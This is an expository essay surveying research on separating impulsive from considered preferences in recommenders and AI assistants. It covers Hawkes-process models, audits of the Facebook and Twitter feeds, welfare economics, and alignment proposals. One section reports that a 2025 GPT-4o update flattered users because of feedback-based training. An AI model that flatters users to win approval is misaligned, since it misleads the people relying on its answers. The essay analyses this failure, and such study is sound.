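In the scrolling model, opening the app is always System 2's decision. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, turned this idea into a method for learning what a user values. Their intuition is that people keep returning to a platform that is useful to them, whereas click-bait brings them back only for a short while. They found the scrolling model too stark, because its user either visits or quits for good. In their model, the rate of visits can rise and fall, and System 1 can cause some visits.

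They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a time, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which the user opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + the sum over past visits of [α₁β₁ × exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ × exp(−β₂s)]

Here μ is a background rate and s is the time since a given past visit. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are how many further visits that visit triggers on average through System 1 and System 2. They depend on what the user saw and on two sets of tastes, one for each system. The rates β₁ and β₂ are how fast the two influences fade. The method rests on the assumption that System 1's influence fades faster.

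In the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. A session with an α of 0.25 for both systems initially raises the visiting rate by 1 through System 1 and by 0.25 through System 2. After one unit of time, these increases have fallen to 0.02 and 0.09, and after two units System 1's influence is almost gone. Someone who returns after two units is therefore responding to System 2's influence, or would have come anyway.

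Agarwal and colleagues prove that data from enough visits determine all the parameters, including both sets of tastes. The proof uses an old result that if two curves fade at different speeds, no other pair of such curves adds up to the same total. The sessions must also be varied enough to reveal every aspect of the user's tastes, and the feed must stay unchanged for at least one short interval. What the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. A platform that showed users more tempting posts after a long absence would violate this condition.

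This improves on using session lengths, which cannot separate pull from span. But the theorem only separates an influence that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one "utility" is a further assumption, much like calling the patient component of Peysakhovich's dieter "System 2".

All the tests used synthetic data from the same model that the program then fitted. One simulated user chose among 1,000 items with ten features. The estimates improved with more visits, and ranking items by the estimated System 2 tastes gave the user the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of both systems' tastes, which stood in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility once the two sets of tastes conflicted even slightly. When the two influences faded at the same speed, the program recovered the tastes poorly.

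In that last experiment, the program had 1,024 records of 1,000 visits each. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues mention pooling data from users who behave alike. This would provide more data but would assume that people with similar habits have similar values.

Agarwal and colleagues also leave out long-term addiction, in which how often someone visits may have little to do with how good the visits are. This limits the method because a person who has checked the same feed every morning for five years, and wishes they didn't, has a reason to return that fades slowly. The program would either count that as utility or absorb it into the background rate. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated on average, and claim only that their method should be a better guide than engagement.

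### Combining choices with ratings

Another way to separate the two influences is to compare what people choose with what they say afterwards. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is what the user gets out of the item, and temptation is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two scores, and they rate what they have consumed using different weights. The method assumes that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices, because rating something takes more thought.

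Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a cat video has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. In choices, enrichment has a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75, while in ratings these weights are swapped. The documentary then scores 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 in choices and the cat video scores 6.5, so the user watches the cat video. In ratings, the documentary scores 6.5 and the cat video 3.5. An observer who knew the weights could calculate the documentary's enrichment from its two scores, since (3 × 6.5 − 3.5) ÷ 2 = 8. If the weights were the same in ratings as in choices, the two scores would be identical and the observer could not separate enrichment from temptation.

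The obvious next step would be to recommend whatever has the most enrichment. Anwar and colleagues explain with an anecdote why this fails. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and returned it four months later unwatched. (The same person eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight.) A recommendation does no good if the user ignores it for something else, so the system should allow for what else the user might do. The best item to recommend is the one with the highest value of

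(chance that the user picks it) × (its enrichment) + (chance that the user doesn't) × (average enrichment of the alternatives)

Suppose users pick the documentary 20% of the time, a popular science show (enrichment 6) 70% of the time, and the cat video 90% of the time.

| Recommended item | If the alternatives average 4 | If the alternative is revision worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4.8 | 8.8 |
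| Science show | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Cat video | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The science show is best for someone who would otherwise waste the evening, because it is good enough and they will watch it. The documentary is best for a student with an exam the next day, because it will probably get them to go back to studying. Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing this way at every step is optimal if the platform knows all the scores. In practice, the platform must estimate the scores, and it has to ask users how worthwhile their other activities are.

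The method did better than four simpler recommenders in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, a recommender based on clicks served users better than one based on their ratings, because it kept them away from those alternatives.

Only part of the data came from people. MovieLens, a site where people rate films, has published 32 million ratings by about 201,000 users, but it does not record which films each person was offered. Anwar and colleagues treated each rating in their sample as a choice, and used a simple recommender to generate the films the person had supposedly turned down. They also assumed that temptation has no effect on ratings. They fitted their model to this mix of real and generated data, then treated the fitted model as correct and used it to simulate 50 rounds of film-watching. Their own recommender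 performed best in the simulation, but they did not test it on people.

There is better evidence for the gap between plans and choices. Anwar and colleagues cite *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), which compared the order in which customers of a DVD rental service queued films with the order in which they watched them. The two orders differed, much as people's choices of a snack for tomorrow differ from their choices for today.

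### Two rankings on Facebook

If fast behaviour contains biases that slow behaviour lacks, an algorithm trained on fast behaviour should be more biased than one trained on slow behaviour. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction for favouritism towards one's own group.

The first experiment was in a laboratory, where 981 people picked four films to watch from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Unhurried people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group, and hurried people were 3.1 points more likely. They chose films recommended by other groups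 17.8% of the time.

The second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat this pattern. The advantage was 0.8 points without hurry and 0.5 points with it, and neither differed reliably from zero.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices from each experiment and another on the unhurried ones. The table shows how many places higher each algorithm ranked recommendations from the user's own group.

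| Training data | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried choices | about 1 | 1.9 |
| Hurried choices | 2.7 | 3.3 |

They point out that an algorithm can show a clear bias even when the choices it learns from do not. It averages over many similar cases, which removes noise, and it ranks, which magnifies small differences. A film with a predicted 18.1% chance of being picked always ranks above one with 18.0%. This matters to anyone who trains a system on human behaviour. It also makes the rankings from the second experiment weak evidence about haste, since the hurried men had shown no more favouritism than the others.

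The researchers next compared two algorithms on Facebook. News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, and learns from quick reactions while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users described their decisions about friends as more deliberate than their reactions to posts. This held on all nine measures, such as how carefully they decided and how long they took, though the overall difference was modest (0.22 standard deviations).

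For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens on a video call while a research assistant recorded the first 60 items in their News Feed. The users rated each post from a person by how much they wanted to see it, from 1 to 7. The assistants noted the poster's apparent race, and the users did not know that the study concerned race. For 436 of these users, the assistants also recorded 60 friend suggestions.

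News Feed put the posts people wanted nearer the top. But among posts that users wanted equally, it ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts by same-race friends that fell in the bottom quarter of users' stated interest appeared almost as high as posts by other friends that fell in the next quarter up. Friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. The pattern was the same in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims.

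This fits the prediction, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate automatic behaviour. The two algorithms do different jobs, and outsiders don't know how either works. Stated preferences were also measured differently, since users rated how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend. People may also have overstated their interest in posts by friends of another race, although they didn't know the purpose of the study, which should have reduced this. The sample was young (26.6 years on average), with a high proportion of women and graduates.

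### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Twitter (now X) lets users switch between an engagement-based timeline and one that shows the newest tweets from the accounts they follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the two to find out what the algorithm adds to users' own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each timeline before the users could see them. They then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

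The table shows how the engagement-based timeline differed from the newest-first one, in standard deviations.

| Measure used by Milli and colleagues | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement-based timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about people on that side. Readers were slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

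Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline, so it is the better timeline by revealed preference. But it is barely better overall when judged by stated preference, and worse for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, there was much less of it, and users did not see more of their own side than before.

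This result complicates a two-system account of bias. On Facebook, ranking by what people said they wanted would have reduced favouritism by race or religion. On Twitter, it increased users' exposure to their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly a System 2 preference. If so, an algorithm that faithfully followed users' considered wishes would keep this bias, and identifying those wishes would not settle whether it should.

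The study has several limitations. It captured one moment, and the third timeline could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With a larger pool, users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects on feelings may not last, since a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties.

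### What else could cause the gap

Both audits find a difference between what an algorithm shows people and what they say they want. Neither was designed to study what happens in a user's mind between seeing a post and reacting to it, and the difference can be explained in several ways without assuming a second system of thinking.

Someone might read every word of a tweet about a flood in their own town and still say, when asked, that they want fewer tweets like it. Both responses are sensible, because a person can want to know about this flood without wanting more tweets about floods in general. Another user might think carefully about an insulting tweet and reply because they believe somebody should. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, so it would have counted this considered reply as a reason to show the user more insults. A third user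 might say they want less outrage because that is the respectable thing to say.

The laboratory experiment by Agan and colleagues comes closest to testing the mechanism, because it changed how hurried people were while keeping the films the same. Nobody ran a comparable manipulation on either platform. A platform could run one by inserting short pauses at random and recording who leaves. If users leave after a pause in a stream of gossip but not in a stream of science videos, gossip probably appeals more to impulse. Even this would not show that users have a second system with its own goals, because some may have lost track of time, like the party guest who hadn't noticed how many chips were gone.

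When designing a better feed, the reason a user clicked on a post matters less if the user has said they dislike that kind of post, because the system can take them at their word. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) makes such preferences easier to state by letting people control a recommender in ordinary language. Like the pantry owner's choice of small bags of Doritos, a request for fewer political arguments is made before the temptation arises. But if the user then clicks on every political argument that remains, the system still needs a way to explain those clicks.

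### A chatbot that flattered its users

Chatbots raise the same problem, although they collect feedback more directly than a feed does. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

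A thumbs-up may not reflect a user's considered wishes, even though it is a stated judgment rather than a click. Anwar and colleagues' model shows why. Suppose a frank answer scores 7 for usefulness and 3 for pleasantness, while a flattering one scores 3 and 9. If usefulness has a weight of 0.75 in the rating and pleasantness has the rest, the frank answer wins by 6 to 4.5. If the weight on usefulness drops to 0.5, the flattering one wins by 6 to 5. A quick tap at the end of an answer could easily give usefulness too little weight for the frank answer to win, and a company that then treated the tap as a pure measure of usefulness would train its model to flatter.

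Return visits might not have revealed the problem any sooner. People may come back for months because they enjoy praise, and Agarwal and colleagues' method would count such a lasting influence as utility.

Another, simpler explanation involves no impulse. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound and is told that it is brilliant cannot yet know that the answer is wrong. They could think for an hour and still give it a thumbs-up. A company could test this by asking some users to rate the answer again weeks later, once the plan has succeeded or failed, and asking others to reconsider after an hour without new information. If ratings fell only in the first group, users had originally misjudged the answers because they lacked facts, and slower thinking would not have corrected their ratings.

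## Whether slow thinking reveals what a person values

Even if a platform could find out exactly what each user would want after an hour of careful thought, it would still need a reason to act on that conclusion instead of on what the user clicked. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour cannot provide this reason. The two-system models simply assume that System 2's preferences are the person's own. Philosophers and economists have argued about this assumption for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

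### Regret, commitment and endorsement

Regret is the most obvious reason to accept that slow thinking reveals what a person values. Hardly anyone regrets eating vegetables, but Geoffrey Fong and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 90% of smokers in four countries said they would not start smoking if they could live their lives again.

People also risk their own money to restrain themselves. In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that would return their deposits after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. Eleven per cent signed up, and the offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points.

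People tend to side with their considered judgments when these conflict with their impulses. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants to resist the craving. Frankfurt thought that when the addict gives in, a force other than his own will moves him. An assistant that fetched the drug would satisfy the addict's craving but go against his considered judgment.

Tan and colleagues give a more modest reason, which is that thinking takes time. A person who had only a moment may not have worked out which option serves their goals, so an observer should give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. On this view, those goals need not belong to System 2.

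The problem with the first three reasons is that most of the evidence for them comes from the planner, since a person opens a savings account or fills in a questionnaire by deliberating rather than by acting on a craving. People asked in a calm moment whether they trust their calm judgment will tend to say yes. Also, 89% of the smokers turned the account down. Some may have doubted that they would succeed, while others may not have wanted to quit as much as a survey would suggest.

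### When the impulse is better

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and his conscience torments him for robbing her. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't go through with it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

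The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this episode in 1974 to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a person's moral principles. Huck has no argument against slavery, and he believes he has done wrong by protecting Jim. An assistant that inferred Huck's values from his considered judgment would have helped him turn Jim in.

Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher, argues that Huck's sympathy is a response to Jim as a person, whom he has come to know on the river, even though Huck could not put this into words. If she is right, the sympathy is as much his own as the principles he absorbed from his town. This counts against the view that Huck did the right thing but acted against his own values.

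A defender of System 2 can answer that Huck reasons badly because he starts from false beliefs about Jim, and that better reflection would also lead him to free Jim. The novel partly supports this, since Huck later writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then thinks about his journey with Jim and tears it up. But Huck never comes to believe that tearing it up was right. An observer who corrects Huck's principles is relying on their own view of slavery, which is a good view but did not come from Huck.

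Slow thinking can also serve an impulse. Benjamin Franklin recalls in his autobiography that he had given up eating fish on principle when his companions fried some cod that smelled delicious. He hesitated until he remembered seeing small fish taken from the stomachs of larger ones. He decided that if fish ate each other, he could eat them, and he ate heartily. He remarked that being a reasonable creature is convenient, since one can find a reason for anything one wants to do. An observer with a record of Franklin's reasoning would have found a deliberate judgment that eating fish was acceptable.

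A model that treats the patient system as the person would misread an anxious planner who turns down every holiday and dessert for the sake of a future that is already secure. It would count each refusal as a success and help remove whatever pleasures were left. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in 2006 that guilt about indulgence fades with time, while regret at having missed out on pleasure grows. Someone could therefore give different answers the next morning and a year later about which choice was the mistake. In experiments by Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, some people even committed themselves to indulgence by choosing a luxury prize over cash worth at least as much, apparently because they would have spent the cash sensibly.

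Deliberation can also lead people to choose things they enjoy less. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to think about why they liked or disliked a set of posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons chose a different type of poster from the rest and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, which may have little to do with why they liked something. This was one small study of a minor choice, but a system that asks users to explain their preferences could cause the same effect.

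### Keeping the choices that agree

Welfare economists have a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They usually ask what people would choose, but this method fails when choices vary for reasons that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12, and it is hard to say which group was mistaken.

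Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options without deciding whether slow thinking reveals what a person values. Roughly, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the same student gave both valuations of the mug, having it would rank above having $3 and below having $8, but would not be ranked against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. The rule never overrules a person's choice, but it can rank less when more of the person's choices conflict.

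An analyst can make the rule more useful by first discarding choices made in faulty conditions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version in which a choice is suspect if the situation impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or do what they wanted. The last condition is awkward because the analyst must already know what the person wanted.

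Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, warns against this circular reasoning, in which economists define mistakes as departures from true preferences and then infer true preferences from choices that were not mistakes. He proposes a narrower test, based on whether the person understood what she was choosing. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers apples to pears but likes bananas best, and she picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her choice of box deserves no deference because she misunderstood what it would bring her. An analyst may also disagree with her preference for apples over pears, but economics provides no grounds for calling that preference a mistake.

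By this test, impulsiveness alone does not make a choice a mistake. Someone who knows what a donut will do to their diet and eats it anyway has not misunderstood anything. The two-system models, by contrast, would override that choice.

### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object to a broader habit in behavioural economics. Many economists assume that a person with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control would have consistent preferences, and they try to reconstruct those preferences from faulty choices. In effect, they picture a rational agent with no psychology of its own, trapped inside a psychological shell full of biases. Peysakhovich's System 2 closely resembles the agent in this picture, since it has a fixed reward function and plans without error.

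Infante and colleagues argue that dual-process theory does not show that slow thinking reveals what a person values. System 1 evolved first, so it should be able to produce reasonably successful behaviour without System 2. Kahneman describes System 1 as calling on System 2 when a problem proves difficult, and a process that evolved to assist another has no obvious need for a complete set of preferences of its own.

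They make the point with a character called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner feels the same pull. He knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the benefits of fruit, but if this doesn't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. His choices can therefore depend on the cake's position, as Joe's do, even though he makes no errors to correct.

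Reflection can make a person's preferences consistent, but possibly in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage encountered a version of this problem when he considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. This table shows the prizes as if each gamble were a draw from the same hundred tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
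| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Then he laid out the tickets in a table and saw that the last column was the same for both gambles in each pair, so it could not matter. Without that column, the two pairs were identical, so his preferences broke his own axioms. He decided that he would not give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

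Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that the axioms did not determine which preference Savage should give up. He decided by consulting a third intuition. If he had started from his preference for gamble 4, he might have kept it and given up his preference for gamble 1. An AI that predicted his considered judgment would also have to predict the order of his thoughts.

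A more practical difficulty is that hunger can affect even choices made in advance, which Peysakhovich's method relies on to reveal System 2's preferences. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day.

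The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that an observer can sometimes tell what matters most to Joe without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answer that regret also depends on the setting. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking him which setting reflects his true self doesn't settle the question, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

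This reply is much weaker against Bernheim, who doesn't assume that true preferences exist. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into one judgment only when a choice or a question requires it. Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the criticism, provided economists rethink its moral foundations. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also describes limitations of Sugden's own proposal, which is to value people's opportunities to choose without reference to any preferences behind their choices.

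Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If a household pays more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity, it has made a mistake whatever it thinks, because price alone determines which tariff is better. They also allow an economist to make inconsistent choices consistent so that a model can use them, as long as nobody claims to have found what the person really wanted. A designer could use a two-system model under the same condition, but would then lose the main argument for letting it override what people do.

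### Diet by day, ice cream by night

Dana, for example, diets during the day but snacks at night. An assistant that does her shopping has asked her several times, in the morning and late in the evening, what she would like to eat that night.

| Options | Dana's choice at 11 a.m. | Dana's choice at 11 p.m. | Ranking by Bernheim and Rangel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit or rice cakes | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit above rice cakes |
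| Fruit or ice cream | Fruit | Ice cream | None |
| Rice cakes or ice cream | Rice cakes | Ice cream | None |

The assistant can safely replace the rice cakes with fruit. To rank the ice cream, it would need evidence that some of Dana's choices were mistaken. If she misread the label and thinks the ice cream contains no sugar, the assistant can disregard her evening choices and rank the ice cream last. The ice cream comes first if the mistake is in her morning choices, for example because she has just had breakfast and wrongly expects not to be hungry later. If she understands the situation equally well at both times, the ice cream has no rank, although the assistant still has to decide whether to buy it.

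Infante and colleagues would say there may be no ranking to find. Dana weighs pleasure against health in the morning and again at night, and gets different results. An assistant that followed Sugden's approach would probably keep both foods in the house and let her choose. That works until she asks it one morning to stop buying ice cream. Her request is also a choice, and if she changes her mind at 11 p.m., the assistant can't work out which choice to honour just by respecting her choices.

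The two camps nearly agree in Dana's case, since one gives no ranking and the other doubts that there is one. The two-system model differs from both, because it would imply that the ice cream is bad for her and should be kept out of the freezer.

### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong proposed a set of normative assumptions in *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019). He starts with partial preferences, the comparisons people make inside their mental models of the world. For example, someone might picture being embarrassed at a party and judge it worse than staying at home, leaving everything else in the background. An AI would estimate many of these preferences, partly from how the person would answer hypothetical questions. The questions should be brief because a long conversation might create the preference it was meant to discover.

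The AI then weights each partial preference and combines them into one utility function. Preferences about preferences can raise or lower the weights. Suppose Dana's wish for ice cream has a weight of 6 and her wish to keep to her diet has a weight of 4. If she also wishes that cravings had half as much influence on her, the weight for ice cream falls to 3 and the diet outweighs it. If she wishes just as strongly that she were less strict with herself, the weight for the diet also halves, to 2, and the ice cream outweighs it again.

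Under this method, neither impulse nor reflection automatically takes priority, and an anxious planner who longs to relax would get some help from it. Its main normative assumption is that a person's wishes about their desires have authority over those desires. This is risky in a case like Huck's, because he regards his sympathy for Jim as a weakness and wishes he had less of it, so the method would reduce its weight. Whether Jim stays free would then depend on the rule for combining weights, which the designer has to choose when the person has no view. Armstrong aimed for an adequate result that avoids disasters, and did not expect to find a uniquely correct one.

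### Norms for a role

Tan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They think people construct preferences from values such as health or honesty, and sometimes cannot say how to trade one value off against another. A person who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. More information might not help. It also does not help when someone's values change because they take up a new way of life, since neither their old nor their new preferences need be better informed.

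Their alternative is to hold an AI system to the standards of its role. They argue that chatbot training already does this to some extent, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant knows it may be wrong about what someone wants. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, but it doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice or try to optimise the person's life.

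At 11 p.m., such an assistant might mention Dana's diet once and then order the ice cream if she still wanted it. A diet coach she had hired might reasonably refuse. The right response to the same conflict between impulse and reflection depends on the role, and nobody has to decide which of Dana's systems is the real one. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives a similar example from hospitals, where nurses may learn to concentrate on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Pooling the preferences of both groups could hide this difference.

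This approach assumes that the people affected can agree on what each role requires, and that their agreement should carry authority. That leaves the hard question to whoever negotiates the standards. People in Huck's town would have readily agreed that a good assistant should help return a runaway slave. Tan and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a good assistant to respect people other than its user, and by wanting everyone with a stake, which would have included Jim, to take part in the negotiation.

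### Layers that change

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) keeps preferences but gives them more structure by treating many values as means to others. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably values it because they value not having flu, so an AI can infer one value from the other. In the paper's formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values.

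Suppose Dana values a good blood test at 100 and believes that giving up ice cream would raise her chance of one from 50% to 70%. Giving it up is then worth 100 × 0.7 − 100 × 0.5 = 20 to her, more than the 8 she gets from eating it. If the true increase is only 5 percentage points, giving it up is worth 5, so the ice cream is the better choice by her own values and her reflective judgment needs correcting. But de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve what people want or what they would want with accurate beliefs, and gives the example of a smoker who thinks smoking is nearly harmless. Correcting such a belief assumes that the person's deeper goals matter more than the plans based on them.

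Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All of them change, partly through contact with AI systems. A recommender that keeps serving short, exciting videos may leave its user less able to enjoy long ones. Because the system then has no fixed set of preferences to discover, Kanwal and Tran ask what kinds of influence it should be allowed to have.

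They propose several limits. One requires the system to keep the total conflict between layers over time below a set tolerance. If Dana's conflict measures 0.4 each night and the tolerance for a week is 2, the week's total of 2.8 is too high. The system could reduce the total by keeping ice cream out of sight, or by persuading her to stop caring about her diet. A second limit therefore restricts how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Others forbid it to make her factual beliefs less accurate, and require it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

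They also want the person to endorse the outcome when looking back, judged by the preferences the person has at the end. This test relies on the person's final reflection, which the system has helped to shape. An assistant would pass whether it had gradually made Dana despise ice cream or despise diets. Only the limit on influence would prevent this, so a great deal depends on the baseline.

Kanwal and Tran describe earlier work in which Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid such choices by allowing a system to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Like Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, this standard is hard to object to but often gives no guidance, and it would probably require most systems to do nothing.

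Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits are normative choices and not the only defensible ones. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. The assistant should be free to change Dana more than the baseline allows if her snacking is an addiction, but not if it is one of the pleasures of her day. Someone has to decide which it is before the limits can be applied.
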